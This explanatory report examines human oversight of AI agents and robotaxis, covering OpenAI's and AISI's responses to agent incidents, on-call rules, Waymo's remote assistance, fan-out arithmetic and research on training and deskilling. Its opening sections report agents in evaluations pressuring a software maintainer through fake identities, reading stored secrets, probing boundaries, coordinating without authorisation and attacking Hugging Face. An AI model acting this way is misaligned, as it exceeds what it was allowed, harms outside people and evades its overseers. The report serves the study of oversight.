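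AISI's responders were therefore much faster than OpenAI's on July 19. It helped that it was a working day, that the evidence was public and hard to explain away, and that people in the field had just read about the Hugging Face incident. AISI's responders also brought in the people who had designed the test and knew what the agents should have been doing. OpenAI has not said when its own evaluation team joined the response.

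AISI found no resulting harm, and people outside the institute deserve much of the credit. The agent used fake identities to try to pressure a maintainer of the software project into accepting its code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI writes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Restricting internet access, as AISI already did in all its other evaluations, would probably have prevented most of this.

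### OpenAI's new rules for responders

OpenAI has since rewritten its rules for responding to alerts. When it described them in August 2026, some were in force and others were still planned.

| Rule | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Staff hear about worrying activity within 30 minutes of a monitor picking it up | A goal |
| The gravest alerts page somebody at any hour, and that person may end the experiment | In force |
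| Responders pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force, as an expectation |
| Software ends the evaluation if nobody answers the page | In development |
| Written triggers, by severity, for when staff must escalate | In development |
| Named decision rights for pausing, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and approving a restart | Planned |

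Under the pause rule, a run now stops unless somebody can show that the alert is false, so it no longer continues when responders are unsure. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. On July 19, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

The rule's effect on June 27 is less certain. The responders knew that alert was real, so on a plain reading they would have had to pause. But a responder could also call the alert a false positive by treating the scan as normal behaviour for a hacking test. The planned triggers should make this harder, because they include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which had occurred by then.

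If staff meet both 30-minute targets, up to an hour can pass between the first detection and the pause. At the average pace of July 11, the agents at Hugging Face would have taken about 320 actions in that time. Most of their actions failed, and the attack lasted days, so a pause within an hour would have prevented nearly all of it. A pause that slow would not help against something like the deletion at PocketOS.

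False alarms could undermine the rules, and OpenAI has not published how many its monitors produce. Suppose an evaluation uses 20,000 agents and the monitors wrongly raise a grave alert about one in every 1,000. Responders would get 20 false alerts, which would take ten hours to handle, some of them at night, if each took the full 30 minutes. Responders who fell behind would have to pause the evaluation, which is safe but expensive. They might also start clearing alerts too quickly, which would return the company to its situation in June.

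Responders also need a quick way to stop the agents. On July 19 they began by stopping individual runs, and they did not fully block new ones until the next day. On July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the prototype's model family, but on July 29 they found another version still in use. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by task or type of agent. In the long term, the company wants software to shut down the most serious cases without waiting for a person to act.

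### Should agents take the first on-call shift?

Boris Tane, a software engineer, would go further and let AI agents answer the alerts. Tane's blog post *On-Call is Now Theatre* argues that agents can already do most on-call work. Tane thinks they should investigate every alert, fix what they can, and page a person with the evidence ready only when they are stuck. Tane has started a company based on this idea but expects most teams won't adopt it.

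Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, replied in August in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein accepts that agents will handle many incidents well. A system must be complex to deal with many kinds of trouble, and agents are, but this complexity also makes their behaviour hard for people to predict. Tane assumes that an agent will call for help when it can't solve a problem. Hochstein fears that it will keep trying and make things worse. People would then join late and have to untangle the original fault and the agent's repairs together. They may even have to fight the agent while it keeps trying.

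The Hugging Face incident offers some support for both. A language model helped detect the intrusion, and others analysed it far faster than people could have. An agent would also have been available at five on a Sunday morning. But Hugging Face's automated sorting did not raise the alarm for much of a weekend. The AI tools that METR's team used to read transcripts sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had assigned those agents to raise alarms.

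Much of the disagreement depends on what the agent on call is allowed to do. Hochstein's scenario requires an agent with permission to make repairs. An agent that could only pause an evaluation and page somebody would have far fewer ways to make things worse, and OpenAI would lose some research time if the pause was a mistake. Permission to pause is riskier where other people depend on the system, as the car-rental customers did at PocketOS, because pausing it causes an outage.

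Even an agent limited to pausing would need better instructions than the staff apparently had on June 27. If it had learned to treat scans from a hacking test as normal, it could have closed that alert in seconds without anyone looking at it.

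## How many people does a fleet of agents need, and what do robotaxis show?

OpenAI has not said how many people were on duty on the weekends when its alerts went off. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has reported that about 70 people were on duty at any time in February 2026 to help some 3,000 driverless cars, or one person for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help, how long each request takes to answer and how many requests arrive at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, far too many requests arrived at once.

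### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance is advice that a person gives from a distance to a driverless vehicle, which still does the driving. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses the example of a construction site where the traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern:

1. The car's software can't establish which lane the cones close, so it sends a question.
2. An assistant who is free receives the question, along with live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The assistant can rewind the video.
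3. The assistant answers. In the hardest cases, they can also propose a path for the car to take.
4. The software compares the answer with what the car's sensors detect, and decides what to do.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote assistance, and their replies are the best public source on the job. Waymo says its assistants answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software settles most questions itself before anyone responds. After answering, the assistant returns to a pool and waits for a question from another car. If nobody answers, the vehicle is supposed to remain safe. Aurora's driverless trucks, for instance, would pull off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

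Waymo's assistants answer specific questions that the cars send, rather than watching the cars continuously. Boredom is therefore less of a problem for them than for the operator in the Uber car in Tempe, who had to watch a road for hours while almost nothing happened. But somebody has to be free when a question arrives. The arrangement also offers no protection when the software is wrong without being uncertain, because the car then sends no question.

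Companies distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. Tesla lets its staff steer a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training when it wrote to Markey. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo draws the line too sharply. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that the company has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though they don't have full control. If he is right, these people's qualifications matter more.

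### Waymo's 70 assistants

The ratio of 43 cars per person is only a rough guide. The 3,000 cars in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) are the whole fleet, including any that are parked or charging. The 70 people include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police, so fewer than 70 are available for ordinary questions.

Keeping 70 Waymo assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. Each week, Waymo's cars drive over four million miles and complete more than 400,000 rides, or about 340 miles and 34 rides per hour of assistant time. If each assistant works 40 hours a week, Waymo needs nearly 300 assistants to keep 70 on duty, before allowing for holidays and illness.

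Outsiders can't work out how busy these assistants are. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo also treats its ratio of assistants to cars as confidential, although it published both numbers above. It does disclose that it plans staffing using expected mileage and request data by city and time of day.

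Markey mostly criticised where the assistants are, which licences they hold and how long signals take to travel between them and the car.

| Company | Where assistants work | Driver's licence | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Half in Arizona and Michigan, half in the Philippines | Philippine for those in the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad (medians) |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100 to 140, at worst 500 |
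| Nuro | US | US | 200 |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Zoox | US | US | At worst 333 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not disclosed |

An assistant needs several seconds to look at the scene and answer, so an extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines makes little difference. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Licences are a better reason for concern, since an assistant may have to apply American traffic law. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in local road rules and reserves the most complex emergencies for its team in the United States.

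### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

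Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, reports that the cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. But so many cars sent requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some stopped in traffic while they waited. Waymo paused the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of a hearing city supervisors held on March 2, 2026 lists over 1,500 stalled Waymos. News reports at the time put the company's fleet in the city in the hundreds, so this figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and police or firefighters handled at least two of those cars themselves. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their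 way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, so those who needed a car moved had trouble reaching anyone. In one case, the company took almost an hour to respond to the city. Waymo apologised at the hearing but declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many assistants it has for each car or when it would have more capacity.

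Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began to have trouble. He pointed out that thousands of stopped robotaxis might block the roads in an earthquake. But Waymo's main remedy was a software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures, and told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and set up a process for handling the most urgent problems first.

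By the test used here, the outcome depended on both software and people. Cars that did not ask for confirmation would have produced far fewer requests, and Waymo was already rolling out that change three days later, so it was feasible. A manager could also have suspended the service while the queue was growing, since that took much longer than the nine seconds at PocketOS. There were too few assistants to make much difference, however well they worked.

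Other surges in requests for help are still possible after the update. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that if a power cut had also taken down the mobile network, the cars could not have received any help. Smith speculates that companies prioritize requests badly when they have too many, which can make delays longer than the shortage of staff alone would. In San Francisco, some robotaxis blocked others. Helping the second car in a line achieves nothing until somebody has helped the first, so an assistant who takes requests in order of arrival may waste much of their time.

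Smith also wants a stricter definition of the "minimal risk condition", the state a driverless vehicle is supposed to reach when it can't continue. A car that stops in a traffic lane may be safe for its passengers but can still keep an ambulance from reaching someone else.

### The arithmetic of a surge

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

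Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention, and interaction time is how long a person takes each time the robot needs help.

The rates in this example are invented, because the companies keep the real ones secret. Suppose that on an ordinary day each of 3,000 cars asks one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The neglect time is then 59.5 minutes, so one person can serve 59.5 / 0.5 + 1 = 120 cars. The fleet keeps 3,000 / 120 = 25 people busy.

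The company needs slightly more than 25 people, because questions arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. The standard formula for staffing call centres gives an average wait of 23 seconds with 26 people on duty, and less than two seconds with 30. With 70, cars would almost never wait.

Now suppose a blackout makes each car send four questions an hour, and each answer takes 60 seconds because the junctions are crowded. One person can then serve 14 / 1 + 1 = 15 cars, so the fleet needs 200 people. The 70 on duty can answer 70 × 60 = 4,200 questions an hour, but the fleet would send 12,000 if every car kept moving.

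A car waiting for an answer sends no new questions, so the other 7,800 questions show up as stopped cars rather than a backlog that grows every hour. The assistants release 70 cars a minute, and each drives for 14 minutes before sending its next question, so 70 × 14 = 980 cars are moving at any moment. Another 70 are getting an answer. The remaining 1,950 are standing still, and each waits about 28 minutes. Half of this backlog would form in the first ten minutes or so, which leaves managers little time to decide.

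The example is harsher than the real blackout, which affected only one of Waymo's cities. Real cars also resolve many questions while they wait. But the example shows how quickly a comfortable surplus can disappear, because four times as many questions, each taking twice as long, make eight times as much work.

This barely shows in a yearly average. If the hypothetical blackout lasted ten hours a year, the average workload over the year would rise from 25 people to 25.2. A manager who looked at that average would conclude that 70 assistants were more than enough.

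The call-centre formula also assumes that each car requests help independently of the others. When that is true, a large fleet is easier to staff than a small one, because random clusters of requests even out. In a blackout, every car in the area may need help for the same reason, so a larger fleet produces a larger surge. A single event can also weaken several protections at once. The San Francisco blackout increased requests, caused delays on the hotline and congested the streets that retrieval crews had to use.

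Keeping 200 people on duty all year for a fleet that usually needs 25 would be very expensive. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has a cheaper approach. It tracks how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves work to another centre or takes some robotaxis out of service. In the invented blackout, 70 people could look after 70 × 15 = 1,050 cars. The company would have to park the other 1,950 somewhere harmless, or they would be left waiting in the road.

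Waymo's growth makes the question more pressing. *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), a recall notice from May, covers 3,791 of its vehicles, and an October headline in the trade publication Claims Journal reported plans for 20,000. At February's ratio, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 people on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because its cars send fewer and fewer requests for help per mile. That is an improvement on ordinary days, but if better software allowed the company to run 20,000 cars with the same 70 people, each person would have 286 cars to deal with when a shared problem arose.

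### The school bus in Austin

In Austin, Texas, somebody was available to answer but gave the wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

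The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved off. There was no crash.

The NTSB has not yet explained the assistant's answer, so the explanations here are only guesses. Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked a US driver's licence or saw outdated video. Neither seems likely, because the assistant was in Michigan and only Waymo's overseas staff don't need a US licence. The stop arms were also still out when the car drove past, so slightly old video would have shown them too. The question's wording may have contributed, since the assistant had to judge both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. Seeing other drivers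 go past may also have contributed. Waymo measures its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage quick answers.

The car would have stayed where it was if the assistant had answered correctly. It would also have stayed if its software had required a car stopped for a school bus to wait until its own sensors detected that the lights were off and the arms were folded, whatever an assistant replied. That rule would occasionally leave a car waiting beside a bus with faulty lights, which seems a minor drawback. The assistant's wrong answer and the lack of such a rule therefore both contributed to the outcome, and the car followed the answer despite the industry's assurance that its vehicles reject bad advice.

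More staff would not have prevented this. In the invented example of an ordinary day, the fleet sends assistants 3,000 questions an hour. If they got one in 1,000 wrong, they would give about 70 wrong answers a day, though most would be harmless. Having two assistants answer every question would raise the number of people needed from 25 to 50, and would help only when the second did not make the same mistake. Two people who look at the same unclear video may well both misread it. It would make more sense to ask for a second answer only when a mistake could kill somebody, as it could beside a school bus.

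### Violations without an assistant

Waymo's cars had been illegally passing school buses for months before that morning, and the company blamed its software for the earlier cases. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes a fault introduced by an update in late summer 2025. A car would stop or slow for a bus, calculate that it was in the bus's way, and drive on too early. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and did not mention assistants. The software made each decision without asking an assistant, so no assistant had a chance to prevent these violations.

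Managers had a chance to prevent later violations. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. On November 24, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district was still asking in mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A pause during those hours would also have prevented the January 12 violation, whatever the assistant answered.

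Waymo finished installing its software fix on November 17, 2025. The district had counted 19 violations by late November and 24 by mid-January. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

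The query does not establish that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The NTSB is also still investigating.

Either agency would help most by publishing how many of the later incidents involved an assistant. If only the one in January did, the problem is still mainly in the software. If many did, Waymo repaired the driving software while the same violation continued through assistants' answers, and it would need to change the question put to assistants, their training or how readily the cars follow their answers.

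### Office and coding agents

The arithmetic applies to any agents that stop and ask a person. In OpenAI's Codex illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed the user's approval. The volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues took 16 seconds to decide on a conventional prompt and 33 seconds on one that stated the action's consequences. If an agent took an action every ten seconds (an assumed rate), it would work for about 139 seconds between requests. One person could then serve about ten agents at 16 seconds a decision, or five at 33 seconds.

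Even this is optimistic, because the person would have to do nothing but answer prompts all day, and the formula leaves out the time it takes to remember what each agent was doing. A prompt that people understand better also halves the number of agents they can supervise, which gives companies a reason to prefer one that people understand less well.

With OpenAI's automated reviewer in place, only three of the 10,000 actions came back to the user. The formula then implies that one person could serve about 1,000 agents. That number is unreliable because fan-out counts only the requests that reach a person. An agent that deletes the wrong table without asking doesn't add to the workload, just as the Waymos with the software fault didn't add to the assistants' queue.

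Many agents can also have the same problem at once, as the cars did. If a password expires and 1,000 agents stop to ask about it, one person could need more than a working day to answer them properly. That person will probably approve the whole batch together, including any request that was different. The problem is harder to notice when 1,000 agents all misread the same ambiguous instruction without asking about it.

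A pause usually does less harm in office work than on the road, where a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance. A coding agent that pauses overnight wastes some time, so it is easier to let such agents stop when nobody is free, unless they are halfway through something that other people depend on, such as moving a live database.

If ten responders had been on duty for the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's July experiments, each would have been responsible for thousands, compared with 43 cars per person at Waymo. The comparison is loose because responders act on alerts, while Waymo's staff answer routine questions from cars. But a single cause that affected many agents would still send responders many alerts at once, just as one that affected many cars would send Waymo's staff many requests. Agents that exchange messages, as these did, can also spread a problem to one another.

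### What the rules require

Lawmakers have started to regulate how robotaxi companies respond to emergencies. New Texas rules will require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The state acted after robotaxis blocked first responders. A California law governs how driverless cars must deal with emergency scenes, including electronic boundaries that keep them out, and San Francisco officials reminded Waymo of it at the hearing.

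There were no federal standards for remote assistance when Markey's office published its findings. Several proposals in Congress touch on it:

- The SELF DRIVE Act would set national safety standards and override state laws on driverless vehicles. A House panel advanced it in February 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported. During the debate on the draft, Representative Lori Trahan cited the San Francisco blackout and asked for more data on unexpected stops and how they affect first responders, according to Smart Cities Dive.
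- A transport bill would require any remote help for driverless trucks to come from within the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) adds that it would formalise incident reporting and require a human operator on board in some cases.
- Markey plans a bill on where assistants work, what qualifications they need, how long signals may take and what companies must report.

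Rules on location and signal delay would not have prevented either case. The assistant in Austin was already in the United States, and the cars in San Francisco waited because too few people were free to respond. The reporting requirement looks more useful, if it covers how often cars request help and how long they wait on the worst days. Regulators could then check whether a company has enough people for a surge in requests. They could also limit how long a car may stand in a traffic lane waiting for a response, and let each company decide whether to meet that limit with more staff, better software or fewer cars on the road.

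## Does training make overseers better, and does relying on agents make them worse?

The remote assistant in Austin apparently needed a driver's licence for the job, but still gave the wrong answer about the school bus. A licence shows that somebody can drive, whereas a remote assistant has to look at a video and answer a question about it within seconds.

Training could teach overseers what the agent can do, or make them better at spotting errors or acting under pressure. There seems to be no published trial from 2025 or 2026 that measured whether training people to supervise AI agents made them better at it. Research on how people oversee AI in real workplaces is only beginning, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and most studies use artificial checking tasks or are theoretical. The evidence on training comes from studies of chatbots, a simulated spacecraft and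 phishing emails.

### Knowing what the agent can do

An overseer who knows where an AI system tends to fail can concentrate on those places, but people new to the job often don't know where they are. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which subject experts oversaw a system that graded students' tests. Most of them began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing the results, which leaves little reason to use the system. Some proposed checking only the tests they expected the system to grade badly, such as those with unusual answers.

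*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) comes closest to testing whether people can learn to predict an agent's failures. The study taught people the patterns in a language model's mistakes on exam questions, then measured how well they could predict when it would fail. Their predictions improved in 10 subjects and got worse in 4. An agent's task may involve hundreds of tool calls, so its failures are probably harder to predict than wrong exam answers.

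Lessons about a model also go out of date. AISI, for instance, relied on experience with earlier models when it decided to give its agents open internet access. An overseer who learned the weaknesses of last year's model could likewise misjudge a newer one.

A general course also can't teach facts about one company's systems, and those were the facts Crane's team and SaaStr lacked. Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of a security or privacy problem were no more careful than the rest.

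### Practising on failures

The best evidence that training helps people spot errors comes from a laboratory simulation of a spacecraft's air supply. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise the system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but it failed during practice for only half of them, missing two of ten faults.

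In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures during practice. When the aid missed another fault later on, the rates were 22% and 18%, so the first group had apparently learned from a single failure during the test. An agent's first failure on the job might be deleting a customer database, so it makes sense for overseers to experience a staged failure in training.

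But the training worked only against the kind of failure the students had practised. At the end of the test, the aid recommended a wrong repair, and 74% of the students carried it out, with no real difference between the groups. A fifth of these students had looked up all the information they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely for faults the aid had missed.

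This limits how much such training can help overseers of agents, because agents fail in far more ways than an alarm does. A developer who has practised on deleted tables may still approve an email with the wrong attachment. The study was also very small, and the aid failed on three of 14 faults. Because the test came straight after the training, the results don't show whether the benefit would last for months in a job where two requests in 1,000 are dangerous.

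*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes more pessimistically that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent people from relying too much on an imperfect aid. The students' wrong repairs fit that conclusion, but their much better detection of missed faults is weak evidence against it, since it comes from one small experiment.

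People might also learn from the failures they see at work. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams and set it to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Those who saw more errors used it less, but that doesn't mean they checked its work any better.

Outside the laboratory, even a bad failure may not change people's habits. One small-business owner interviewed for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and the result almost embarrassed her in front of them. She kept relying on chatbots because she felt they had raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

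Training people to check more might not help much either. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but those who missed a hidden defect never ran the check that would have exposed it. They needed to recognise that the evidence they had could not show whether the code was correct.

### Phishing drills for 19,500 hospital employees

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. They resemble an agent's dangerous requests because they arrive among many harmless messages, while the person is trying to do something else. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. Over eight months, the organisation sent them ten kinds of fake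 phishing email. In four groups, employees who clicked the link saw one of four versions of a training page, and in a fifth group they saw an ordinary error message.

Trained employees fell for 17 fewer of every 1,000 phishing emails than untrained employees did. The content of the email mattered far more than the training. A fake notice about resetting an Outlook password fooled less than 3% of each group, while one about vacation policy fooled 30% to 32%. How recently employees had taken their mandatory annual security course made no significant difference.

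Few employees paid much attention to the training pages. They completed only 24% of the sessions, and over half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who had finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for later emails. The lesson may have helped them, but careful people may also be more likely to finish a lesson. Ho and colleagues think low engagement partly explains why earlier laboratory studies, in which volunteers spent several minutes on the material, found larger benefits.

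The hospital result is probably a fair guide to what training would do for most users of coding agents, who would get a short online module at best. A company could expect more from full-time overseers, because it can give them paid time for exercises and check that they complete them. Even so, a better prompt looks more promising than a course. The best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested cut approvals of unsafe requests by 31 percentage points, a much larger gain than the 1.7 in the hospital study, although the two studies measured different things.

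### Acting under pressure

The evidence is thinnest on whether training helps people act when something is going wrong. The students in the spacecraft simulation had two small side tasks, which tests divided attention and is quite different from deciding at five in the morning whether to stop an expensive evaluation. Better preparation could be one reason AISI's staff stopped their runs much faster than OpenAI's did, but outsiders don't know whether either team had ever rehearsed a shutdown.

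Quick and correct reactions also achieve nothing if the controls don't work. In 25 of the 42 failed interventions and handovers that Wang and colleagues found, the system had relatively little autonomy, and it usually carried on after the user objected. For example, the companion chatbot Replika continued making sexual advances after users rejected them. Training would have helped these people only if it had shown them an effective way to stop the system.

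### Bainbridge's irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the remaining tasks and the duty to take over when the automation fails. Failures usually follow something unusual, so taking over needs more skill than the routine work did. But operators acquire and keep their skill by doing the routine work, which the machine now does. They also know less about what the system has been doing, and must find out before they can repair anything.

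The problem gets worse as the automation improves, because failures become rarer and stranger while the operator gets less practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that the operators of the time had learned their skills by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have. Many people who oversee coding agents today also learned by doing the work themselves. Grigorev, for instance, knows Terraform well enough to teach it. A developer who has only ever asked an agent to run Terraform may not be able to repair a set-up by hand.

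People who rely on agents could therefore lose existing skills or never develop new ones. Researchers have studied skill loss mainly in medicine, and the failure to learn new skills in programming.

### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, which let the researchers compare examinations done without AI before and after the tool arrived.

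In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of the 648 examinations performed without AI (22.4%). The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies.

The main objection is that the patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may also have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Zhou also says it is unclear how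 patients ended up in the later group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal and adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

Budzyń and colleagues concede much of this, but the drop remained when they adjusted for patients' age and sex. The later group also included more men, in whom doctors usually find more adenomas. In examinations with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, still below the rate before doctors had the tool. Either the doctors had got worse and the AI only partly made up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The data don't show which explanation is right.

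A larger study in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
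|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The results are compatible with a small lasting loss among the experienced doctors, but hardly with one as large as the Polish drop. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his co-authors on the Norwegian study suggest that timing may explain the difference, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Perhaps people pay less attention while they are used to having help, and recover when it is gone.

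That would be good news for doctors who give up the tool, but less so for overseers, who use agents every day and have to take over when one fails. Their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors. Still, finding polyps with AI help is very different from supervising an agent, because the doctors carried out every examination themselves, while someone who delegates a task to an agent may not practise it at all.

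### Learning to program with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help stops people from learning new skills. They had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask a chat assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, on average, than those without it. That is about 15% of the available points, though the paper gives the difference as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which is the skill an overseer needs most. The programmers without AI probably learned this skill by running into more errors and having to solve them on their own. Using AI did not make people significantly faster on average.

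Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. The two who let it write the code and then asked about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better programmers may just have asked better questions.

The trial measured learning over about an hour, not the loss of skills that programmers already had. It also used a chat assistant instead of an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because users don't have to think about what to ask, which is plausible but which they did not test. The result does at least run against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which sells coding agents.

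Companies that want their staff to practise without AI may find this hard to enforce. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, people who delegate work to agents practise less and think less critically, so their skills and attention decline. They then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Companies also use people's approvals and ratings to train models, so if tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents that are even harder to oversee.

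Researchers have measured only some of these steps in people who use agents.

| Step | Evidence from users of agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Attention declines during a long session | Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, though fast clicking may partly explain this | Mackworth's experiments with a moving pointer |
| People rely on checks that miss errors | Interviews with developers; the hidden defects that programmers missed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues | Research on automation since the 1990s |
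| Existing skills fade over months | None known | Colonoscopy, with conflicting results |
| New skills don't form | None known | Shen and Tamkin, with a chat assistant |
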